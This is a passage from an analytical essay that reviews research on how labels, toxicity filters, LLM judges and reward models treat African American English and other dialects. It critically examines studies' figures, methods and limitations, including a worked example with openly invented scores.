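Rules can also conflict or fail to settle a case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles for chatbots. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of the pairs examined from two safety datasets. In other pairs, every principle that favoured a response favoured the same one, but the human labellers had chosen the opposite response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

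Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too harsh. The principles came from a separate project, so the labellers had not been asked to follow them, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. The result still suggests that a list of sensible principles is a poor guide to what a preference dataset rewards.

With free judgement, by contrast, the label doesn't show who the labellers were. In the bread example, we can't tell whether any of the six people who chose A spoke AAE, and B might have won with a different ten people.

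Labellers' answers also may not always express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often answer a question because someone asked it, or make up a view on the spot. They also point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller and comforting to another. When they removed the least consistent labellers from their data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. In a small check for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response only 68% of the time.

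Asking labellers what they value may not help much. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that people's stated priorities matched the qualities they perceived in responses, but on average had almost no relation to measured features of the text. A labeller could sincerely say that dialect doesn't matter and still reward standard grammar.

### Recording the guideline behind each label

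*Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes guideline-centred annotation, which would make rule-based labels easier to check. Labellers read a text and choose the guideline or guidelines that apply to it, without ever seeing the final categories. A fixed table then converts each guideline into a category. The dataset keeps both the guideline and the category, so a developer who later changes the table doesn't need to pay for new labels.

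Ruggeri and colleagues compared two ways of labelling 200 sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. One pair of people labelled each sentence directly, and another pair chose which of 12 guidelines applied to it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on the category in two batches was 0.54 and 0.62 for direct labelling, and 0.46 and 0.58 for the guideline method. Agreement on which guideline applied was much lower, at 0.29 and 0.39. The guideline method also took about 150 minutes per batch, compared with 60 for direct labelling.

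The extra time produced information that ordinary labels lack. In 115 cases, the guideline pair disagreed about which guideline applied, but in 66 of those they agreed on the category. With ordinary labels, those 66 would have counted simply as agreement. The pair who labelled directly said they relied more on their own criteria and less on the guidelines as the study went on, which their labels alone would not have shown. The agreement figures are rough because only two people used each method.

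The same thing happened with a classifier trained to match social media comments to guidelines on sexism. It correctly flagged 788 comments as sexist but picked the wrong guideline for 423 of them.

Applied to preference data, the method would require a labeller who rejected answer B to cite a guideline. If the guidelines were as general as InstructGPT's, the labeller could cite "clear language" to justify a penalty for dialect. But a reviewer could then find every comparison decided on "clear language" and count how many of the losing answers were in AAE, which isn't possible with ordinary preference data.

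More recent work gives the guidelines to language models. Kim et al. (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, put guidelines written for people into an LLM's prompt and imitate the discussions in which human labellers settle hard cases. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a similar cycle of labelling, evaluation and revision. Both methods are meant to reproduce labels that follow existing guidelines, so they keep whatever view of correct English those guidelines contain.

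Wording affects LLMs' verdicts as well as people's. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment in which LLMs judged whether someone had broken a rule. Changes to the system prompt and the rating scale's labels shifted the verdicts, but they still depended on both the rule's text and its purpose. An LLM judge might therefore be able to apply "do not mark down AAE grammar" sensibly, but a developer would need to test it with more than one wording of the prompt.

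## Toxicity labels and safety filters

People who label posts to train a toxicity classifier often don't know who wrote a post or for whom. In African American English, *I saw his ass yesterday* can be friendly, because *his ass* means little more than "him". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective, a classifier from Google's parent company Alphabet, gave this sentence a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for *I saw him yesterday*.

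### From labels to classifiers

Sap and colleagues examined two sets of tweets that researchers have often used to train classifiers. Paid online workers had labeled about 25,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate the probability that it was in African American English. This probability correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the smaller set and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. The correlations with hate speech were much weaker. In the larger set, the correlation with "hateful" was 0.14, and it fell to 0.05 when tweets containing the n-word spelled with a final *-a* were excluded. Black speakers often use that spelling harmlessly among themselves.

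Classifiers trained on these labels repeated the pattern. The one trained on the smaller set flagged 46% of the AAE tweets that labellers had not called offensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in wording typical of white neighbourhoods ("white-aligned" tweets). Yet it was more accurate overall on AAE tweets, at 94% compared with 88%. This can happen if labellers marked most of the AAE tweets as offensive. If they marked 90 out of 100, for example, a classifier could catch all 90, wrongly flag 5 of the other 10 and still be 95% accurate. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that this classifier worked better for AAE.

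On a separate collection of tweets, the same classifier gave tweets in AAE an average 39% probability of being "offensive", against 19% for tweets in white-aligned English. These figures are the source of the often-repeated "twice as likely". The gap was smaller when Sap and colleagues grouped tweets by their authors' self-reported race (20% for Black authors, 13.5% for white authors), presumably because many Black authors tweet in AAE only sometimes or never. The comparison assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge.

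Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber ran a similar test in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), using five datasets with different kinds of labellers. They trained a simple classifier on each dataset and applied it to tweets by people whose wording was mostly typical of Black or of white neighbourhoods. They then repeated the test on tweets containing the n-word ending in *-a* and on tweets containing *bitch*.

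| Labellers | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio | Ratio, tweets with n-word | Ratio, tweets with *bitch* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Crowdworkers, set A | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
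| Crowdworkers, set A | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Crowdworkers, set B | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Crowdworkers, set B | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Sap and colleagues used sets A and B. The activists were feminists and anti-racism campaigners, but their labels still produced a ratio of 2.0, so recruiting people who care about discrimination did not remove the gap.

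Most ratios shrink when the tweets being compared contain the same word, and one clearly reverses. A ratio of 1.0 does not necessarily mean that a classifier is unbiased. The classifier trained on set A called 99% of the tweets with *bitch* offensive in both groups, which left almost no room for a difference. The two words also explain only part of the original gap. The n-word spelling appears in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and *bitch* in 1.7% and 0.5%. Combined with the published flag rates, these figures imply that the two words account for about 2 points of the 11-point gap between 17.3% and 6.5%. Other swear words may account for some of the rest. Davidson and colleagues suspect that harmless features of AAE contribute too, but they did not test which features the classifiers had picked up.

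The way researchers gathered the tweets probably made the problem worse. AAE is scarce in pretraining and preference data but common in set A, because researchers built the set by searching Twitter for terms from an online list of hate speech, and AAE speakers used some of those terms more than other people did. The classifier's training examples of AAE therefore came mostly from tweets already selected as possible hate speech.

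### What labellers believe and what they are told

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) examined whether toxicity labels stem from the labellers' own beliefs. They asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they personally found 15 posts, including five in African American English (AAE) and five that expressed anti-Black views. Another 173 people rated 571 posts between them.

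People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They also rated the AAE posts as more racist, but this correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. White and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. In the larger set of posts, some of which contained swearing or slurs, conservatives rated AAE as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Later papers often cite this work for the claim that racist beliefs make people label AAE as toxic, and the effect it found is in that direction but tiny.

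The questionnaire also measured belief in a "correct" way of using English. This belief had no significant link with ratings of the AAE posts in either study, which counts against the idea that standard language ideology drives toxicity labels. But four survey questions may be a poor measure of a bias that, as Milroy says, feels like common sense, or people may have been reacting to the words rather than the grammar.

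Changing the instructions had a clearer effect. Sap and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets, with different workers for each version of the task. Workers who saw only the tweet said it could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings of tweets in African American English. That share fell to 33.1% among workers who also saw a computer's guess at the dialect, and to 30.1% among those who saw a guess at the author's race. Ratings of whether the tweets offended the workers personally changed less, and the change was statistically significant only for workers who saw the guess at race.

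This is the experiment that Röttger and colleagues cite as evidence that prompts about dialect reduce bias. But besides naming the dialect, the instructions told workers that some words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave the n-word ending in *-a* and the suffix *-ass* as examples that are harmless in AAE. Workers may have learned something about AAE or followed a rule. About three quarters were white, and some may not have wanted to look prejudiced. A developer who only wants different labels may not care which explanation is right, but it matters a lot for the claim that the original labellers went wrong because they didn't recognize the dialect.

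### Filters that err in opposite directions

Sap's and Davidson's classifiers are old and simple. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that check people's requests to image generators. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in SAE and had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, rewrite each in five other varieties, including Chicano English, which is common among Mexican Americans. The filters included NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial service.

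| Variety | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by LatentGuard | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6% | 37.3% | 30.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 52.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 45.2% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.3% | 41.9% | 28.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 41.7% | 25.4% |

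NSFW-T blocked far more harmless prompts in Chicano English and AAE than in SAE, but fewer in Jamaican English. OpenAI's service almost never flagged a harmless prompt in any variety, but it missed slightly more of the harmful ones in dialect than in SAE. It missed 70% of the harmful prompts even in SAE, so dialect accounts for little of its failure on this test. LatentGuard caught more of the toxic prompts in dialect than in SAE. Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging, although a filter should catch toxic prompts. LatentGuard also flagged about twice as many harmless prompts in AAE as in SAE (8.1% against 3.8%).

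A filter might react to any unfamiliar spelling rather than to dialect. To check this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the SAE prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did on a numerical measure of similarity. In the Chicano English comparison, the typos lowered NSFW-T's false alarms by 0.12 points, while dialect raised them by 28.17. The difference is the paper's headline figure of 28.29 points. The control did not rule out a spelling effect in every case. The share of harmful prompts that OpenAI's service caught fell by 4.6 points in Jamaican English and by 2.8 points with typos alone.

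A bigger worry is that some of the translations add content or slang as well as dialect grammar. In one published example, a "dynamic jump trick" on a skateboard became "a sick jump trick and stuff" in the AAE version, and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.05 to 0.92. In another, the translation added "all messed up" to the description of an unmade bed. On the similarity measure, harmless prompts in Chicano English scored 0.61 against their SAE originals, while two different SAE prompts from the same category scored 0.56. Some of that distance must come from dialect form, and when another model translated the prompts back into SAE, automated scorers found almost no change in meaning or toxicity. But no native speakers checked the prompts. The 28-point gap is therefore good evidence about the text GPT-5.4 produces when asked for Chicano English, but weaker evidence about what Chicano English speakers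 write.

Kim and colleagues then trained their own copies of NSFW-T on different mixtures of the prompts. Copies trained only on SAE had false-alarm rates that differed by an average of 11.5 points between dialect and SAE. When dialect made up 1% of the training data, the difference fell below 0.2 points. The test prompts came from the same translator as the training prompts, which must have made the task easier. Still, the result suggests that a filter needs surprisingly few examples of a dialect to stop flagging harmless prompts for being written in it.

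Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that judging a message by its words rather than by what it does causes filters both to block harmless text that resembles abuse and to miss abuse in forms they have not seen. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells safety systems, and the paper doesn't test their proposed alternative. Still, the argument plausibly explains Kim's results. It also implies that raising a filter's threshold to spare harmless AAE posts would let through more abuse aimed at AAE speakers.

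### Language models as toxicity judges

Many platforms now prompt a language model to judge toxicity instead of training a classifier. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) is an early test of such judges, covering 60 varieties in 10 groups of related languages. For each variety, Faisal and colleagues measured a judge's accuracy, meaning how often its rating matched the human label, then compared the standard variety with its dialects. Dialect consistency, which they defined as 100% minus the average difference in accuracy, averaged 96%, while accuracy itself averaged only 49%.

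The 96% consistency score could hide unequal treatment of dialect, because it compares only how often a judge is right in each variety. A judge that is right about half the sentences in both the standard variety and the dialect scores 100%, even if it gets different sentences right in each, or is too harsh on one and too lenient on the other. The prompt also asked the judges to say how far dialect affected their view, which could have reduced any bias. Most of the dialect text came from translation software or rule-based conversion. The three judges were small models even for 2024, so the study provides little evidence about the models that platforms would use today.

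### What happens when the sentences match

The difference in flag rates between two groups' posts depends both on how a filter treats a given sentence and on which sentences each group's posts contain. Suppose a filter flags 90% of texts with the n-word ending in *-a* and 2% of all other texts, regardless of dialect. With the word frequencies that Davidson and colleagues found, it would flag 4.0% of Black-aligned tweets and 2.1% of white-aligned ones. A word that appears in about 2% of Black-aligned tweets would nearly double their flag rate, even though no other feature of AAE affects the filter.

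Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, show how much it can matter whether the test sentences are matched across groups. They had four current language models from Chinese developers classify sentences from HateCheck as hateful or not. Many of HateCheck's templates appear once for each of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and Black people. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences) above 95%. One, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, a gap of at least 6.8 points. On matched templates the gap was 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

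Of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people, 8 were sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups, so a model that wrongly flags them will look biased against those groups in particular.

Wang and Song varied the group a sentence mentions, not the writer's dialect, so their result can't show that Sap's or Davidson's gaps would disappear if sentences were matched in the same way. It does show that a raw difference in flag rates is a poor estimate of how a filter treats dialect itself, and Davidson's keyword test supports this. Even with matched sentences, two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. One of these models classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike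 and the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

Setting the reclaimed slurs aside as an artefact of the test also seems unsatisfying, because if a platform blocks them, the people it silences are mostly members of the groups that reclaimed them. Matching sentences separates the effect of a word from the effect of everything around it, but doesn't determine whether the filter should flag the word.

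### Reclaimed slurs as a disputed standard

HateCheck labels "We fought hard for queer rights" as harmless and "That's only natural for a queer like you" as hateful. HateCheck tested four classifiers in 2021, and they got only about 18–40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs right, as Sabadin and colleagues recount. The same classifiers handled harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly, so they had evidently learned to recognize harmless uses of swear words but not of slurs.

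For easy cases like the one about queer rights, this is plainly an error. Harder cases depend on who is speaking to whom. Davidson and colleagues describe a dispute over how to label the n-word ending in *-a*. An earlier dataset had let labellers decide from context whether it was offensive, and critics replied that it should never be treated as offensive because AAE speakers use it so widely. Davidson and colleagues accept that a filter shouldn't penalize Black speakers for the word, but ask what it should do when a white user directs the word at a Black user. A filter given only the text can't distinguish these two uses.

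Members of the group concerned can disagree with each other, so asking them may not settle the matter. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had Black, LGBTQIA+ and women labellers assess 300 posts, each containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed. Average agreement, on a scale like Fleiss' kappa where 0 is chance, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for an anti-gay slur and 0.21 for *bitch*. Knowing the author's identity would not have solved the problem, because agreement on whether to report the post as hate speech was still only 0.18 when labellers assumed that the author belonged to the group.

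Only 21 people completed the labelling, and most heard about it through networks for AI researchers. They had no training in the task, so some of their disagreement may come from misreading. But in interviews, labellers traced their views to their upbringing and experience, which is consistent with real disagreement. A linguist could correct a filter's errors on AAE grammar, but no expert can settle when the n-word is acceptable, because members of the community themselves disagree.

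Written policies don't always settle whether a friendly use of a reclaimed slur is allowed. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compared the policies of four moderation systems. Meta's Llama Guard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanizes people for characteristics such as race, so it should allow a friendly use. Google's ShieldGemma explicitly prohibits racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group, so it is unclear whether its policy allows the same post.

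Chance and Chang then ran these four systems and four general-purpose language models on the 300 posts. None reliably agreed with the community labellers, and all did worst on the n-word. The labellers also disagreed with one another most about that word, so the poor results there may partly reflect the lack of a stable answer to match. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. Detailed guidelines made far more difference to Röttger's human labellers. A platform that turns its moderators' handbook into a model prompt therefore can't assume that the words will have the same effect.

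## Paired-text tests of reward models

A reward model shapes how a chatbot writes, rather than deciding whether a text gets through as a toxicity filter does, so even a slight penalty on dialect could change the chatbot's output. A paired-text test can reveal such a penalty, but it is hard to write two versions of a text that differ only in dialect.

### Making the pairs

*VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that converts SAE into AAE using rules for 11 features of AAE that linguists have documented. The program analyses the grammar of each sentence and changes it wherever a rule applies, so *She studies linguistics* becomes *She study linguistics*. Three AAE speakers from Atlanta judged each of 2,556 converted sentences. Depending on the rule, a majority accepted 91–98% of the changes, but all three accepted only 58–85%.

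The speakers judged only whether the words and their order "make sense", so they could approve a sentence that no one would write. When Ziems and colleagues later let speakers replace a conversion with their own wording, the speakers did this for about a fifth of the sentences from one large dataset. Some rules also make changes where they shouldn't, such as removing the *'s* from the brand name Reese's Pieces.

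A program that converts text into a dialect also uses each dialect feature at almost every opportunity, while speakers use it some of the time and vary it with the setting. Ziems and colleagues warn that their converted text may look exaggerated. *Lost in the Request* (2026), which tests email assistants on dialect, uses the highest density of features that linguists have documented and calls this a deliberate worst case. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes language models trained to use more documented dialect features, and finds that adding features doesn't always make the text more recognizable as the dialect.

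People can rewrite texts by hand instead. For *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,019 tweets in SAE. A classifier had labelled the tweets as AAE with at least 99.9% confidence. The workers had to be in the United States but did not have to speak AAE. Native speakers checked 156 of the pairs and judged that the two versions had the same intent in 90% of them. Workers also had to replace the n-word and spell out acronyms, which changed some of the content. They translated the last five words of each tweet separately from the rest, which probably made the SAE versions read less naturally.

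Both methods pair an original text with a translation that may be clumsily worded. The translation is the AAE version when Ziems's rules produce it and the SAE version when Groenwold's crowdworkers write it.

A language model can translate between AAE and SAE, but it tends to change more than it should. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, and nothing else, but it nearly always corrected typos as well. If a model did that while turning AAE into SAE, the score gap would include whatever the reward model gives for correct spelling. *RATE* addresses this by rewriting each text twice. For dialect, a researcher would have the model turn an AAE text into SAE and then back into AAE, and would compare the reward model's scores for the two rewrites. Typos are corrected in both, so the effect of the corrections cancels.

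The unintended changes cancel only if the model makes the same ones in both directions. That seems doubtful for dialect, since a model may tidy text when rewriting it into SAE and add slang when rewriting it from SAE into a dialect. GPT-5.4 did the latter when it added "sick" and "and stuff" to a prompt about a skateboard trick.

Language models also use features of AAE at the wrong rates. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) compares their imitations with real tweets. A GPT model used habitual *be* about twice as often as people did. A Llama model used it about a tenth as often as people did, but used *ain't* 3.6 times as often as they did. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), models continued conversations, and 5–7.5% of their turns contained any of five AAE features, compared with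 14% of human turns.

### An example with invented scores

Suppose a researcher has four questions, each with a better and a worse reply, and has written every question and reply in both varieties. The scores below are invented.

| Question | SAE prompt, better reply in SAE | SAE prompt, worse reply in SAE | AAE prompt, better reply in AAE | AAE prompt, worse reply in AAE | AAE prompt, better reply in SAE |
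|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a burn | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Bread that didn't rise | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| A missed bus | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| A parking fine | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Average | 2.1 | 1.175 | 1.4 | 0.925 | 1.9 |

In SAE, the reward model scores the better reply higher for three of the four questions, so its accuracy is 75%. In AAE, it also gets the bread question wrong, so its accuracy is 50% and the accuracy gap is 25 percentage points.

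The better replies average 2.1 when everything is in Standard American English and 1.4 when everything is in African American English.

To test whether the reward model favours replies in the user's own dialect, the researcher keeps the prompts in African American English (AAE) and changes only the dialect of the reply. Replies in Standard American English (SAE) score 1.9 on average and those in AAE score 1.4, so training with this reward model would push a chatbot to answer AAE speakers in SAE.

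The last column also shows how much of the score gap comes from the prompt and how much from the reply. Changing only the prompt from SAE to AAE, with the same SAE reply, lowers the average by 0.2, from 2.1 to 1.9. Changing the reply as well lowers it by another 0.5, to 1.4. Of the two main studies of reward models and AAE, one concentrates on the prompt and the other on the reply.

### Seventeen reward models on converted text

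Mire and colleagues built their main test from RewardBench, which is in standard English. They removed items that contained computer code, because changing a word of code can break it, and kept 1,843. They converted each item's prompt, preferred response and rejected response with Ziems's grammar rules, and then with PhonATe, a program that respells words to suggest AAE pronunciation. Linguistics students who speak AAE had rated PhonATe's output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

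All 17 reward models were less accurate on the converted items. Their accuracy in SAE ranged from 70% to 89%, and the drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points. The average drop was 4 points, or about 70 more errors across the 1,843 items. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

The published examples give reason to doubt that dialect alone caused the drop. One prompt asks for 45 divided by 9, and the conversion turned the correct answer into "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." The rejected answer was "22.5", which contains nothing to convert. A reward model that had chosen correctly in SAE switched to 22.5. Mire and colleagues list eight such reversals, and in four of them the rejected response is a number or a one-line refusal that the conversion hardly changed. They picked these cases as illustrations, so that proportion may not be typical. But if the conversion garbles long,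 good answers and leaves short, bad ones mostly unchanged, accuracy will fall even if the reward model does not penalize AAE itself.

Other conversions changed the meaning. A refusal to fulfil "that request" became "I cannot fulfill no request", which means refusing every request. Some broke the grammar of both varieties, as in a response that begins "I'd am happy to help you".

Rewording standard English also lowers reward models' accuracy. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had a language model paraphrase RewardBench items without changing the dialect. A conventionally trained reward model lost about 5 points on ordinary chat and on reasoning, 7 on harder chat items and 12 on safety. The comparison with Mire's results is rough because the reward models and the selection of items differ, but Mire's 4-point drop is no bigger than one would expect from any rewording of the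 benchmark. Wu and colleagues suspect that reward models have partly fitted themselves to the benchmark's style, in which case any departure from that style will lower accuracy. The drop would still disadvantage people who write AAE, but it is weak evidence that reward models handle AAE worse than other unfamiliar wording.

The score gaps are harder to dismiss because all 17 models scored the SAE versions higher on average, with d between 0.44 and 1.03. If Mire and colleagues calculated d by dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation of the pair-by-pair differences, as is usual with a paired test, and those differences follow a bell curve, the SAE version scored higher in about 67% of pairs for the model with the smallest gap and 85% for the model with the largest.

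Changing the dialect of the prompt made little difference. All 17 models still scored SAE replies above AAE ones when the prompt was in AAE, with d from 0.34 to 0.85, compared with 0.39 to 0.96 for SAE prompts. The SAE advantage was slightly smaller with AAE prompts for 13 of the models.

Some of this may come from the language models on which developers build reward models. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that SAE continuations were easier to predict than AAE ones for all six language models tested, even when the preceding text was in AAE. But when the models had to choose between two continuations of an AAE text, one of them, Gemma-3, picked AAE 63% of the time.

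### The same models on human-written pairs

Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs in which people wrote both versions, and the consistent penalty disappeared. Of these pairs, 2,019 came from Groenwold's tweet dataset. The other 346 came from *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), which draws on online posts and transcribed speech, with SAE versions written by AAE speakers.

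| Comparison by Mire and colleagues | Range of d (positive favours SAE) | Average d | Models favouring SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted RewardBench text | 0.44 to 1.03 | 0.68 | 17 of 17 |
| Converted replies to SAE prompts | 0.39 to 0.96 | 0.62 | 17 of 17 |
| Converted replies to AAE prompts | 0.34 to 0.85 | 0.57 | 17 of 17 |
| Human-written pairs | −0.65 to 0.34 | −0.07 | 6 of 17 |

Eleven models gave the AAE versions higher average scores, and nine of these differences were statistically significant. Ten of the 17 effects were tiny, below 0.2 in either direction. RM-Mistral-7B penalized converted text the most, with its average score falling from 1.03 to 0.08.

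The three models that most favoured AAE were all chatbots trained with direct preference optimization. These chatbots have no separate reward model, so Mire and colleagues scored a text by how much more probable this training had made it. But five of the 17 models were trained this way, and another of the five, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, favoured SAE the most of all 17.

Mire and colleagues also checked whether texts that a classifier rated as more like AAE got lower rewards. On the human-written texts, the correlation was negative in nine models, meaning that more AAE-like texts tended to get lower rewards, and positive in eight. (The paper's prose reverses the meaning of a negative correlation at one point, but the caption of its results table is correct.) This analysis doesn't compare matched pairs, so differences in topic could produce the correlations in either direction.

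The two sets of pairs may conflict because reward models penalize odd spelling and broken sentences, which the conversion programs produce but people writing AAE mostly don't. The classifier data somewhat supports this. Conversion raised the average probability of AAE in the responses only from 0.06 to 0.10, far below the 0.39 for human-written AAE, though part of that difference comes from topic.

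Another explanation is that the crowdworkers' SAE was stilted and scored lower as a result, hiding a real penalty on AAE. The scores may also mean little, because the human-written texts are not replies to anything, so Mire and colleagues gave the reward models an empty prompt. Reward models are trained to score answers to questions, and nobody knows how well they can score tweets that don't answer one.

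The human-written pairs deserve as much weight as the converted ones. They contain real AAE, though in the wrong kind of text, and the AAE in the converted pairs is doubtful even though the text is the right kind. Mire and colleagues' broad conclusion that reward models disfavour AAE rests mainly on the converted pairs. Those pairs show that 17 reward models gave lower scores to the output of two conversion programs. Neither set shows whether the same models would give lower scores to a helpful answer written by an AAE speaker.

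### Changing the prompt instead

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The test used 1,200 reasoning problems in SAE and AAE versions. Yang gave each reward model a problem with its correct answer as the reply, and kept the answer the same while changing the dialect of the problem:

$$\Delta r = r(x_{\text{SAE}}, y) - r(x_{\text{AAE}}, y)$$

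Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the reply. A positive value means the same answer scored higher after the SAE version of the problem.

| Type of problem | Average gap across ten models | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 | Yes |
| Mathematics | +0.04 | No |
| Logic | −0.08 | Yes |
| Planning | −0.14 | Yes |

The sign of d changes with the task, and its magnitude is at most 0.25 on any task. The averages combine reward models with very different scales, so a few models with widely spread scores count for more than the rest. For individual models, the gap across all tasks ranged from −0.22 to +0.48. Two reward models from the research institute Ai2, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, had gaps with opposite signs. The gap was +0.41 for the one built on the version without instruction training and −0.19 for the one built on the instruction-trained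 version.

In a second test, Yang collected tokens (words or pieces of words) that appeared only in the dialect texts or only in the SAE texts. Each reward model scored every token as an answer to "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" The dialect tokens scored higher, with an average d of 0.27 across five dialects and 0.24 for AAE alone.

Yang concludes that reward models favour dialect tokens in isolation but can penalize dialect in context. The token test is poor evidence that they favour dialect tokens, because the two groups of tokens don't match in meaning. The dialect tokens include *wanna* and *lil*, and the SAE tokens include *Calculate* and *regardless*. *Calculate* is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, and would be just as strange if AAE speakers used it more than anyone else.

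*The Dialect Tax* also covers earlier stages of training. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, produced 0.07 more tokens per word for AAE tweets than for their SAE versions. Yang then had nine language models process reasoning problems one character at a time. If the way tokenizers split text caused the models' lower accuracy on AAE, the gap with SAE should have narrowed, but it widened in five models and narrowed in four.

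Yang measured the similarity of gradients, the adjustments a model would make to its weights after reading a text, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. An AAE problem and its SAE version scored 0.35, while two unrelated SAE problems scored 0.57. The models would therefore learn less similar things from one problem in two dialects than from two different problems in SAE. But an SAE problem and a copy with 15% of its characters deleted scored 0.36, so unfamiliar spelling of any kind may have much the same effect as dialect.

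### Why a gap between prompts may not matter

Mire and colleagues' reply test kept the prompt fixed and changed the reply, which measures how a reward model scores a chatbot that writes AAE. Yang's main test kept the reply fixed and changed the prompt, which measures how a reward model scores an answer to a user who writes AAE. In the invented example, these gaps are 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. A reward model could have either gap without the other, so the studies don't contradict each other.

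They also differ in what their results imply for training. A reward model learns from two replies to the same prompt, and its loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose someone adds an amount $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt $x$, choosing a different amount for each prompt. For any two replies A and B,

$$\left[r(x,A) + c(x)\right] - \left[r(x,B) + c(x)\right] = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

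The added amount $c(x)$ cancels, so the reward model predicts the same choices and has the same loss. Preference data of this kind therefore can't determine $c(x)$. The SAE and AAE versions of a question are two different prompts, so each can have its own $c(x)$. The data fit equally well whether AAE prompts carry a penalty, a bonus or neither.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding $c(x)$ also makes no difference to the chatbot that best meets the training objective. That chatbot's odds of giving one reply rather than another depend on the same difference in rewards, so $c(x)$ cancels again. The chatbot can't choose its users' dialect, so a bonus or penalty that applies to every reply to a prompt gives it no reason to prefer one reply over another.

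In the invented example, adding 0.2 to every score after an AAE prompt removes the gap between prompts, so the better SAE replies average 2.1 after either kind. The accuracy gap is still 25 points and SAE replies to AAE prompts still lead by 0.5, because both measures compare replies to the same prompt. But the overall score gap falls from 0.7 to 0.5.

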